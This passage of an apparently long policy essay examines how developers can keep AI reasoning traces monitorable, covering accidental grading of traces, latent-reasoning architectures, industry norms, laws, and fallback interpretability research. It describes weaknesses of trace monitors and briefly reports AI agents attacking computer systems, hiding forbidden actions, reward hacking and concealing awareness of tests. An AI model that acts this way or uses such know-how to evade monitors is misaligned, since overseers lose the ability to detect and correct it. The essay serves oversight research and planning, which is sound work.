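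The paper did not propose a ban on training on reasoning traces. It acknowledged that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if grading the reasoning made a model much better aligned. It also made no recommendation on whether to publish traces. Public traces would let users report problems but would also give companies a reason to train the traces to look safe.

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed more specific norms. One is "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs [chains of thought] to 'look nice.'" The Forum also recommended that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that must write out long reasoning, until methods for studying a model's internal activity provide similar insight. It added that other considerations may override these recommendations.

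Taken literally, "all else equal" settles very few decisions, because a company tempted to grade traces or change its architecture expects to gain something by it. The Forum gives the example that a developer might refuse a slight gain in capability that makes traces much harder to read. Between that case and one where keeping traces readable means giving up nothing, each company has to decide for itself. The norm has no threshold, so a company could depart from it repeatedly and still truthfully say it had considered monitorability.

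The wording is loose because, as Korbak and colleagues warn, a firm commitment to preserve traces in their current form could stand in the way of better safety methods, which might include grading individual steps of reasoning. A strict rule would block changes made for good reasons as well as those made on bad excuses, and in 2025 researchers did not know how much pressure a trace could withstand.

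### The norm in practice

Companies can train on reasoning traces by accident. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had mistakenly given their graders access to traces during training.

Anthropic disclosed its most extensive case in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had exposed the reasoning traces to the reward function in about 8 percent of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had gone unnoticed for a long time. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research and a co-author describe the case in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). They also point to an earlier error that had affected far fewer of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the traces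 of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this.

Anthropic could have found the larger error easily. Greenblatt and his co-author suggest reading 100 random samples of what the graders received. The error affected 8 percent of episodes, so the chance that none of the 100 samples would contain it is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would probably have missed the smaller error, which affected less than 0.01 percent of episodes and so had less than a 1 percent chance of appearing in 100 samples. To catch rare errors, a developer can automatically alter the trace, leave the rest of the attempt unchanged, and check whether the reward changes. Greenblatt and his co-author think a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

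Readers of their article disagreed about whether the error had done any harm. One argued that it affected office work, the use of computer interfaces and a few scientific tasks, where the grader should score only the result. Another replied that a grader might well mark a model down for writing that it intended to cheat. A rough comparison of two later models suggests that the damage was small. Traces reached the graders in 7.8 percent of episodes for Opus 4.7 and in far fewer for Opus 4.8, but the reduction had no significant effect on Anthropic's tests of covert behaviour and monitorability. However, the two models also differ in other ways.

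The article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then scanned earlier training runs with an automated system it had built to detect training on reasoning traces, and found that it had made the same kind of mistake with several released models. For the reasoning model GPT-5.4 Thinking, an affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the training episodes.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially damaged monitorability, mainly because seeing the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found no difference in its score, but did not repeat this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, OpenAI graded traces on purpose, and the properties it measured did not change substantially.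 All but one of these experiments graded traces on more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

OpenAI added information in response to Redwood Research's criticism of a draft. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. The evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models.

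The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and that the grader penalized it each time. Since 1.5 percent of all episodes were affected, this would happen in 15 episodes per million (the review mistakenly gives 150). The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without any change in its monitorability score. Redwood Research put the chance that the training had suppressed such warnings at perhaps 3 percent. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful act, but researchers would have lost an early sign that something was wrong with its goals.

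Whether 15 episodes in a million could matter depends on the total number of episodes, but OpenAI treats the scale of its training as a commercial secret. The reviewer found the company's evidence reasonable if readers trust OpenAI, but thought it wouldn't convince anyone who suspects the company of reporting selectively.

The accidents show that good intentions were not enough to keep graders from seeing traces. Both companies employed people who had co-written the paper asking developers to protect monitorability, and Anthropic made the mistake more than once, though it relied less on traces than OpenAI did. An automatic check like the one OpenAI built would do more to keep this part of the premise true than another statement of principle. But the reviewer warned activists and company staff against focusing too much on accidental grading. Training on the outputs of older models, or on final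 answers alone, could plausibly have changed the traces more than these errors did.

### Architecture and scale

A developer that never grades a trace can still lose the ability to monitor it. Pachocki says that OpenAI has tried to follow a rule of not supervising the reasoning process, yet its ability to rely on traces is shrinking. He gives several causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. The company has to supervise many of those messages, so the boundary around the reasoning is harder to keep.
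- Models are becoming better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better initial training has made models much more capable even when they write out no reasoning at all.

The last of these is mainly an effect of scale. A larger model does more computation for each piece of text, so it may need to write less to solve the same problem. A company could stop this only by limiting the growth of its models, and neither of the Frontier Model Forum's preferences about rewards and architecture includes such a limit.

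Architectural changes can have the same effect more abruptly. In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, in part of GPT-6 Astra. Such a model repeatedly passes information through some of its layers before it writes the next piece of text, so it can reason further without writing anything down. The method also saves computing power, which matters to customers who complain about the price of the best models, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* Leaving traces ungraded does not prevent this, because the reasoning never appears in the trace.

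Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". But the Forum's brief had stated only a preference that other considerations could override, and cheaper computation might be one of them. Safety researchers and OpenAI apparently disagreed about how binding the norm was, and its wording was not enough to resolve the disagreement.

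Pachocki answered that the depth of Astra's computation, meaning how far it can reason before it has to write something, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in a single step. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, takes this to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for latent reasoning.) Pachocki also said he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

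Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. If OpenAI can loop part of a model, another company can loop more of it, and each step may look small compared with the last. Some researchers therefore want a norm that no company ever gives up monitorability for performance. Such a norm would be easy to state, but it would forbid harmless changes along with dangerous ones. A limit on depth would be a compromise. Pachocki's figure describes one model and doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, but a company could publish a similar figure as a ceiling for future models.

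### Competition and the choice of lever

Keeping reasoning traces readable costs money, and the companies that pay for it may fall behind those that don't. Plain English is an inefficient medium for a machine's reasoning, so a rival whose model does more of its reasoning internally could offer the same ability at a lower price. Every developer might prefer that all traces stay readable and still gain by being the first to abandon them. Once one has done so, the others have less reason to keep theirs readable.

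According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Pachocki warned against such a race after the report about Astra. Even a false rumour could start one, because rivals who believed that OpenAI had given up on readable traces might stop protecting their own. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on his essay, attributes the speed of his reply to this danger.

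Companies also have a commercial reason to keep reasoning traces readable, because the traces can help them improve their products. Baker and colleagues used traces to find faults in OpenAI's training tasks during training, and fixed them before they spoiled more of the run. This benefit may not outweigh a large saving in computing costs, but it reduces the net cost of keeping traces readable.

A company's own policy is the quickest protection to put in place. OpenAI could hide its traces and leave them ungraded without anyone's permission, and it can enforce the rule with software. But the policy doesn't bind rivals, and the company can change it just as quickly. An industry norm can cover more companies, but only those that choose to follow it. The main penalty for breaking it is criticism like Adler's, which depends on outsiders finding out. In Astra's case, they learned about the architecture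 from an anonymous source.

Published measurements make it harder to hide a decline. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability tests so that other developers can report comparable results, and it has added scores to the system cards of several older models. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the speaker said that most policies for protecting traces involve complicated trade-offs, and that the only two ideas that seemed to have no significant downside were developing measurements and using them in training and release decisions. But measurements shape the future only through such decisions, and a developer can publish a falling score and still release the model.

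Constantin reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the kind of disclosure Korbak and colleagues requested into a filing to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models. A confidential filing can contain details that a company would not publish, such as a model's architecture or the scale of its training. Those details were missing from the arguments over Astra and the accidental grading. However, the duty to report a loss of monitorability does not require companies to prevent it.

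Only law could require every developer in a country to accept the tax, which would remove much of the advantage of refusing. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that, for accountability's sake, companies must not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinize. They begin with the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' traces was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. Without readable traces, a court or regulator might know what an AI system did but have little idea why.

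Pachocki also wants to go beyond voluntary promises, with mandatory safety bars that a company would have to clear before scaling up its models further. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce them. His colleague Micah Carroll made the same case, saying that it was hard to rely on every company to slow down voluntarily and that without shared bars "we're just waiting on other incidents".

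A national law would leave foreign competitors free to undercut the companies that obeyed it, and traces could deteriorate before it passed. It would also need an agreed measure of monitorability. OpenAI's public test suite is a start, but some of its tests use private or restricted data, so outsiders cannot reproduce all of the company's results.

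## Preparing for a premise to fail: research that survives a change in how AI is built

Company policies, norms and laws may all fail to keep reasoning traces readable. Developers would then need safeguards that work without traces, and researchers may take years to develop some of them. RAND's method for identifying which ones to start early is to assume that these measures will fail and plan again.

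### Planning again after an imagined failure

The planners begin by describing a world in which the premise has failed, in only as much detail as they will use. For example, if an enemy has made American long-range weapons useless, engineers who must restore them need to know exactly how the enemy did it, but officers revising the Army's doctrine mainly need to know what the Army can no longer do.

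The planners then devise responses, which Dewar and colleagues define as general ideas for dealing with the changed world, together with the main actions needed to carry them out. A response has to suit that world and be something the organization can do. Planners usually find several responses with merit. They can keep more than one, because nobody knows enough about the imagined world to work out a single response in detail.

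Finally, the planners pick out the actions that cannot wait. Royal Dutch/Shell did this when oil prices had begun to fluctuate wildly and its planners doubted that they would settle down. The planners imagined a world in which traders bought and sold oil and petrol like any other commodity, and in which Shell could make money by trading. The trading could wait until there was a market, but a trading system generally takes years to design, so Shell started early and had its system running by the time the oil price collapsed.

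### One failure at a time

A premise that can fail in several ways produces several cases, even under RAND's rule of examining failures one at a time. Traces might become unreadable because a new architecture moved the reasoning inside the model, because larger models no longer needed to write much down, or because training turned the text into a shorthand that people can't follow. Counting each case alone, these three have seven possible combinations. The cases also need different responses, since a translator might cope with shorthand but would be useless if the model wrote nothing.

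Dewar and colleagues think exploring every combination in advance would take more effort than it is worth, so planners should study a combination only if they can show clearly that it has special effects. If the list of single cases is still too long, planners can roughly compare the effort of working out each response with the risk it addresses. They start with the cases that need the least effort relative to the risk and leave the others for later planning cycles.

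The range of three to six worlds is only a guide. RAND took the upper limit from business experience, and the lower limit exists because having fewer than three suggests a lack of imagination. Planners who must defend every world rigorously may use two, and those who want to explore how uncertain the future is may use a dozen or more.

In AI safety, latent reasoning combined with automated research should probably be an exception. Automated researchers might develop a latent-reasoning architecture sooner than people would, and developers would then lose readable traces just as AI was producing more work than people could check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that automated research might be easier to oversee than human research, partly because AI systems leave logs, traces and records of their internal activity that could make auditing easier. Latent reasoning would remove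 part of that advantage.

### A world in which models reason unseen

A failed-premise world for readable traces might begin like this:

> It is the spring of 2028. The leading models do nine-tenths of their reasoning internally and then write a short summary for the user. They cost half as much to run as models that reason in text, and no major developer still sells the older kind.

The details are invented, but the scenario is plausible enough to plan for. The experts the UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether latent reasoning would become dominant.

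Small research models already work this way. In a method called CODI, once the model reaches a marker that opens its thinking, it feeds the output of its final layer, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input instead of choosing a word to write. After a few such steps, it closes its thinking and writes the answer. A monitor reading the model's text sees only "The answer is 60", where an ordinary reasoning model would have written out two calculations.

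In the imagined world, trace monitors stop working, and the norm against grading traces loses most of its purpose because there is little left to protect. Investigators can no longer read what an AI agent was planning when it broke into another company's computers, and evaluators lose their clearest sign that a model has recognized a test. Losing traces also makes policymakers harder to persuade. Taylor counts traces among the most compelling evidence for convincing decision-makers to act, and a sentence in plain English is easier to show a minister than a pattern of numbers.

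Access limits and monitors that watch a model's actions still work. Taylor describes monitoring actions alone as a floor for oversight, because it catches obviously incriminating harmful acts but misses others. In OpenAI's March 2025 experiment, a monitor without access to the traces still caught more than half of the cheating. People could also still read the messages AI agents send each other and the notes they save, if developers kept these in text.

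The UK AISI's experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions and adding control measures, such as blocking or undoing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. If so, a developer could concentrate on those safeguards. If not, it would need stronger evidence before release that the model itself was aligned. RAND's method lets planners carry both responses forward and look for the parts that must start now:

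- Researchers can record traces and internal activity side by side while the traces are still readable. The traces then serve as an answer key for testing tools that read internal activity alone.
- They can try out those tools on small latent-reasoning models.
- Control teams can rehearse catching sabotage without looking at traces.
- Governments and outside evaluators can negotiate access to models' internals, which may require a contract or a law.

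The side-by-side records are the most urgent, because nobody can make them once models stop writing out their reasoning. The longer the other work takes, the sooner it must start. Retiring the trace monitors can wait until they stop being useful.

### Early tests on latent reasoning

Tests on small models suggest that tools for reading a model's internal activity could replace part of what a trace provides. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint. Each model answered the same question twice, once with a remark such as "I think the answer is 1020" and once without. A model counted as having relied on the hint if the hint changed its answer to the suggested one. The monitor saw only the run with the hint. The hints were always correct, because repeating a wrong answer would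 have revealed that the model had used the hint.

The models had about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. One wrote out its reasoning, one answered immediately, and two used latent reasoning. The latent-reasoning models rarely used hints, so the researchers trained all the models further until they gave the hinted answer more than 93 percent of the time.

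The most consistent monitor was a probe that read a model's internal activity as it answered, and it worked well whether or not the model had reasoned in text. On school mathematics problems, monitors that read the model's written reasoning could match the probe, because that reasoning often didn't lead to the answer the model gave. Written reasoning helped less on commonsense questions, where many arguments can support the same answer. Ferreira and colleagues translated the latent reasoning into text and trained a monitor on the translations, which made up for the missing written reasoning in mathematics but not on commonsense questions. On unfamiliar question sets, the monitors mostly kept their performance in mathematics but got worse on commonsense questions.

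The researchers ran every question twice, so they knew exactly when a model had relied on a hint, and they trained the probes on those labels. But a developer looking for sabotage has few real examples to learn from, and none of the kinds that models have successfully hidden.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. On logic problems, two leading latent-reasoning models almost always reached the same answers without their latent reasoning, so there was little to interpret. Where the models did need it, the researchers could recover the expected steps for up to 65 to 93 percent of the correct answers. When they tried to recover the reasoning without knowing the expected steps in advance, as a real monitor would have to, they found a verified line of reasoning for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. A failure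 to decode the reasoning may therefore be a sign that something is wrong, but investigators would still lack an explanation for most of the wrong answers, where they need one most.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) used probes to find meaningful reasoning steps in the internal states of models with up to 8 billion parameters. When the researchers adjusted those states along directions the probes had identified, the models reasoned better, which suggests that the models were using what the probes had found.

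These results may make latent reasoning look easier to interpret than it usually is. CODI and similar methods train a model to compress reasoning that it, or another model, first wrote in steps people can follow, so it is not very surprising that researchers can recover those steps. A model that learned latent reasoning from rewards alone would be less likely to reason in steps that people recognize.

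### Research directions against three changes

Latent reasoning is only one possible change to the paradigm, the prevailing way of building frontier AI. Models might also keep learning after release. Taylor describes future systems that update their weights between sessions or store memories as lists of numbers that people can't read. Automated research might speed up development so much that new models arrive faster than people can examine them.

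A paradigm-robust portfolio is a set of research projects chosen so that some of them stay useful after a change in how AI is built. The table below shows what each of five research directions would depend on after such a change.

| Direction | Models reason unseen | Models keep learning after release | AI automates research and speeds it up greatly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Internal activity still contains concepts that people can recognize | Tools still fit after the weights change, or researchers can quickly refit them | People can trust the AI systems that build and check the tools |
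| Training for honesty | The model knows why it acted and reports it, with no trace for comparison | Later learning doesn't wear the honesty away | Developers still have time to train and test each new model |
| Evaluation | Tests are realistic enough that the model behaves normally | Evaluators can repeat tests on the model as it changes | Evaluators can keep up with the number of new models |
| Theory | Its definitions fit systems that don't reason in words | Its results cover a system whose goals may change | People can tell whether AI-written proofs address the right problem |
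| Policy and institutions | Rules require evidence of safety without specifying traces | Legal duties follow the model after each update | Governments can act within weeks |

Checking a model once, just before release, may not be enough if the model keeps learning afterwards. An audit or probe from March might no longer describe the model accurately by June. Taylor recommends measuring whether a model's internal concepts shift during reinforcement learning, because such shifts could make it harder to fit good probes afterwards. The same measurements would help developers prepare for models that never stop learning.

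Automated research is the one change that could also strengthen oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that it could free human researchers to spend more time on oversight and produce better or cheaper oversight tools. Developers could also monitor AI systems that do research continuously, which human employees would not accept. These benefits all depend on whether developers can trust the AI that builds the tools and does the monitoring.

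Theory depends least on any particular architecture, but a theorem about agents with fixed goals will be of little use if real systems don't have fixed goals. Research into what counts as good evidence is more likely to survive a change of paradigm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Common interpretability methods can fail similarly, producing plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, which would apply equally well to a latent-reasoning model.

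Policy work can support several of the other directions. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests for behaviour such as deception need more than a model's outputs. Outside evaluators can examine a model's internals only if the developer or the law allows it. Other institutional work doesn't depend on seeing inside a model. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, includes a chapter on societal resilience, which covers monitoring the wider AI ecosystem, responding to incidents and building institutions for AI agents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) also offers measures that policymakers can take now to prepare for a loss of control over AI.

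### Projects that fail together

A research portfolio can look broader than it is when its projects all depend on the same tool. A developer might pay for four fallbacks: probes that detect deception, a tool that translates internal activity into text, training for honesty, and an automated auditor. But the developer might use the same AI model to label the examples for the probes, check the translations, grade the honesty training and run the audits. If that model cannot recognize a certain kind of deception, all four projects may miss it.

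The translation tool can also depend on the model it examines. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool built from two language models. One turns internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. Both start as copies of the model being examined, so they may share its blind spots.

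The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so it could in principle produce wording that works well as a code between the two copies but misleads a human reader. The evidence so far is more encouraging. In all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and the team checked its main findings with independent methods.

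Probes, translation tools and honesty training may also all depend on models continuing to use concepts that people share, so they could fail together if models stop doing so. The UK AISI lists shared concepts among the properties of current systems that may not last, and the experts in its study disagreed about how far models will develop concepts of their own.

Automated research would create more of these connections. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that AI systems may help write the software that later oversees them. If they do, oversight is no longer an independent safeguard, because a misaligned system could attack it too.

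A developer can look for shared dependences by completing the sentence "This stops working if" for each project. Projects that would fail for the same reason are not separate fallbacks. Taylor also advises developers to keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. These sources should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as those used in training. For example, if a developer uses one probe to penalize deception, a second probe built from the same data would be a poor independent check.

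### How ready the fallbacks are

In May 2026, the UK AISI's researchers judged the fallbacks immature. A few commercial systems had begun to use simple probes, but more advanced tools were still experimental. Most ways of training models to support oversight were at an early stage, though many of the experts thought such training could, with enough effort, become a central part of oversight as traces became less useful.

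By December, Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. It had mainly aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying models' thinking at other levels of detail. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic has built some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

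The change came partly because traces were becoming less useful. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team also needed to investigate why models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, which often meant finding out what a model was "thinking" at the time.

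Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards problems where it could measure its progress.

The newer tools have had some success at the job trace monitors now do. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the translation tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. But Opus 4.6 reasons in text, so the audit could not show how well the tool would work on a latent-reasoning model.

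Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to earn a reward, and the company built probes that detect this signal in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

These probes need training examples, which could be a problem if a new paradigm arrived before anyone had collected them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons inside a model as detectors, which requires no training examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could serve as a stopgap while researchers gathered data on a new kind of model.

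Shone and Dunlap also examined methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. A method that worked would be a useful fallback, because a model cannot misuse knowledge it doesn't have, no matter how it reasons. But most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

Some researchers think the outlook for full explanation is better than the two companies' change of direction suggests. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In an old image-recognition model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After engineers changed the design of such models to help them learn better, 99 to 100 percent of those neurons were easy to interpret. If Cammarata is right, a change of architecture could make models easier to understand.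 However, the essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and results from image models may not carry over to models that can plan sabotage.

For a developer that might lose readable traces within a year or two, tools that work in 18 months are a better hedge than a complete theory that might take ten years. But researchers are tuning these tools to current models. If the next paradigm is very different, a deeper understanding of how networks learn might carry over even if finished probes do not. Two leading teams are now putting more effort into near-term work, so fewer people are working on this longer-term research.

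### The case for breadth, and its limits

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes a general argument for spreading the risk. A "depth-first" plan is a chain of steps, each of which needs some condition to hold. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan serves as the example. The essay lists eight of the many conditions on which this plan depends, including these:

- AI improves without unexpectedly large jumps.
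- Tests can reveal a model's dangerous capabilities.
- The company spends enough computing power on alignment when it could use it for something more profitable.
- An AI that is useful enough to solve alignment is not already a threat to humanity.

According to the essay, the whole plan fails if any one of the eight conditions fails. If each has a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent. Any further condition that might fail would lower that chance.

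A breadth-first plan combines actions that depend on different conditions. Action X works if condition A holds. Y works even if A is false, provided that B holds, and Z works if A and B are both false but C is true. If each condition independently has an even chance of holding, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one will hold. The essay notes that Google DeepMind's plan already has some breadth, since it aims both to align a model and to limit the harm if the model is misaligned. The essay recommends more breadth, especially at the top level of a plan, and proposes laws requiring companies to prepare for a list of possible futures.

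The arithmetic depends heavily on the conditions being independent. Suppose each condition still has an even chance of failing, but a single event with a 20 percent chance of happening would make all three fail. The chance that every action fails then rises from 12.5 percent to about 24 percent. A change in how AI is built could be such an event, so adding projects helps much less if they share a weakness.

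One commenter on the essay doubted that a truly broad plan was possible. If AI could become vastly superhuman after a few hours of training, with no warning signs, no plan would help. Otherwise, people would have to build a chain of AI systems in which each one reliably aligned the next. On this view, every plan depends on that chain, so breadth elsewhere adds little. The objection is strongest for plans that aim to build superintelligent AI. A plan to halt AI development before then doesn't need the chain. The essay points to a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who considered four possible futures and preferred building an "off switch" and then halting.

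Breadth also takes people away from other work. An interpretability tool may need a full team for a year before it detects a problem, and a group of twelve that splits into pairs to prepare for six futures may finish nothing. The same group might do more good by making one fallback reliable. Some kinds of breadth, however, need very few people. Another commenter suggested adding stories about well-behaved AI to models' training data. The commenter doubted this would have much effect but thought it would need few resources and not interfere with anything else.

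Researchers who prepare for an unknown paradigm may also prepare for the wrong one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team favours problems that provide empirical feedback, which researchers can't get from a type of AI that nobody has built. Even the small models now available may mislead them. CODI passes a finished thought back into the model as its next input, whereas the looped design reported for part of GPT-6 Astra repeats some of its layers before writing each piece of text. A tool that decodes CODI's thoughts one at a time might find nothing comparable in a looped model.

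Safety work that doesn't assume a particular AI design is less likely to become irrelevant when designs change. A sealed computer system limits what any model can reach, and a log of a model's actions helps investigators however the model reasons. These measures can't reveal what a model intends, but developers can build them before anyone knows which paradigm will come next. Researchers who prepare for a new paradigm are unavailable to make current systems safe, so how much to spend on more speculative research is partly a budgeting question.

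## Deciding when to act: warning signs and lead times

Dewar and colleagues don't think an organization would necessarily be wrong to start all its shaping and hedging actions at once, but doing so is usually impractical. Their method therefore includes a test for finding the actions that cannot wait for a later planning cycle.

### RAND's warning-time test

Planners answer three questions about each action and the premise it concerns:

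- How soon might the premise fail?
- How well can people foresee the failure?
- How long will the action take to have its effect?

"How soon" means the earliest plausible date, which may be years before the most likely one. "How long" covers everything that must happen before the action works, including finding the money. Army planners could not change the budget for the next two years, so even their most urgent proposals had to wait two years for funds.

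The planners then follow a decision tree, first determining whether there will be any warning. If so, they compare the length of the warning with the time the action needs. In RAND's picnic example, clouds might give the host fifteen minutes' warning of rain. Carrying the table indoors takes five minutes, so the host can wait until clouds appear. Clearing a room for it takes an hour, so the host should do that before the guests arrive.

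If a premise would fail without warning, the planners ask whether the action would still help if they started it after the failure. Suppose a sudden shower arrives. The host can still carry the table in after the first drops, because a little rain won't hurt it. But the rain would put out the barbecue before anyone could move it, so the barbecue has to be under the eaves from the start.

The tree has no branch for how soon the premise might fail, but this also affects when to act. If the earliest plausible failure is ten years away and an action takes two years, the organization can leave the action for a later planning cycle even if it expects no warning. The tree also leaves out cost, so when the tree's result is to start now, the organization's leaders should consider the action but may still decide that it isn't worth the money.

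### Why shaping usually comes first

Dewar and colleagues would start most shaping actions immediately, because by the time a signpost appears that would prompt an action, the action often should already have worked. For example, a country that relies on a lead in precision weapons should work on defeating countermeasures before any exist, because it is generally too late to begin once the first one appears.

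Some shaping actions could backfire if taken too early. Opening diplomatic relations with Latvia might have helped to break up the Soviet Union, but it might have been counterproductive before there were serious signs of Soviet weakness, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall. Planners may therefore need a signpost for when such actions have become safe.

Hedging actions depend on signposts more often than shaping actions do. Planners can work out what to prepare without any signpost, but they may want clear evidence that the premise is failing before they carry out preparations that would badly disrupt current operations. Hedges that cannot wait for such evidence need funding in the current budget.

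Surprise is also a reason to start some hedges early. RAND's example is the anti-tank weapons that appeared in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. An army may first see a new weapon in battle, and if it has been waiting for a signpost, it then has no time left to prepare.

### Four actions put through the test

Suppose a developer making plans at the end of 2026 relies on the assumption that its current monitor will keep catching at least 90 percent of staged sabotage, and will catch far more with reasoning traces than without them. The developer believes this assumption could fail within 12 months and expects three months' warning, roughly the time between its first tests of a new model and the model's wide use. These figures and the lead times in the table are invented for illustration.

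| Action | Time until it works | Can it wait for a three-month warning? |
|---|---|---|
| A company norm against training on reasoning traces | 6 months: 1 to build the checks and 5 to train the next model under them | No |
| A law requiring developers to disclose monitorability scores | 18 months | No |
| A research programme on tools that work without traces | 36 months | No |
| A standby plan for an unreadable model | 2 months to write and rehearse, 1 week to carry out | Yes, if the warning comes |

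Adopting the norm cannot wait for a warning, because the warning would come from a model whose traces had already deteriorated. Adopting the norm then would protect only later models.

This problem is worse for the disclosure law, because the law would produce many of the warnings. If a government waits for public evidence that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor before it requires companies to publish such evidence, it might not get any until there is an accident.

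The research programme would take three years, so even if it began today, it would finish two years after the earliest plausible failure. RAND's tree leads to "start now" both for an action that would be just in time and for one that would be far too late. The developer therefore has to work out what the researchers could deliver within 12 months, and cover the gap with safeguards that already exist, such as limits on what a model can access.

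Under the standby plan, staff might stop using a model for sensitive work if its traces become unreadable, and return to an older one. Three months' warning would be enough to write and rehearse the plan. But if an architectural change made traces unreadable without warning, the developer would spend two months writing the plan while the model was in use, so it should write the plan now. Carrying it out would disrupt the business but take only a week, so the developer can wait for clear evidence before doing that.

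The results depend heavily on the three-month figure. With two years' warning, the norm and the law could wait, but the research programme could not. With one month's warning, even writing the standby plan would be urgent. A developer should therefore go through the tree separately for each way the premise could fail, since a gradual decline caused by larger models would probably give more warning than a sudden change of architecture.

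### What makes a signpost useful

A clear signpost has to be both unambiguous and genuine. Dewar and colleagues mention a bank robber with an unloaded gun and a buyer who insists that an offer is final. Both signals are unambiguous but may be false, so planners should prefer signposts that are hard to fake. A company can easily state that it remains committed to readable traces, so its statement is weak evidence of whether the traces are readable.

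Shell chose its signposts well. Its planners reasoned that Soviet reform would need leaders, so they listed politicians and economists who might fill that role, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Shell had decided in advance what to look for, and Gorbachev had no reason to stage the appointment to influence Shell.

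One premise may need several signposts, and planners can save effort by watching some of them only after another has appeared. They also need to decide who will watch the signposts. Outsiders can measure some properties of reasoning traces themselves but need a developer's cooperation to measure others. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the interface it used did not consistently supply summaries of the model's reasoning. According to Astra's model card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

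Two good signposts are how well a model can control what it writes in its trace and how much it can work out without writing anything, because both should change before trace monitoring fails.

### Control over the trace

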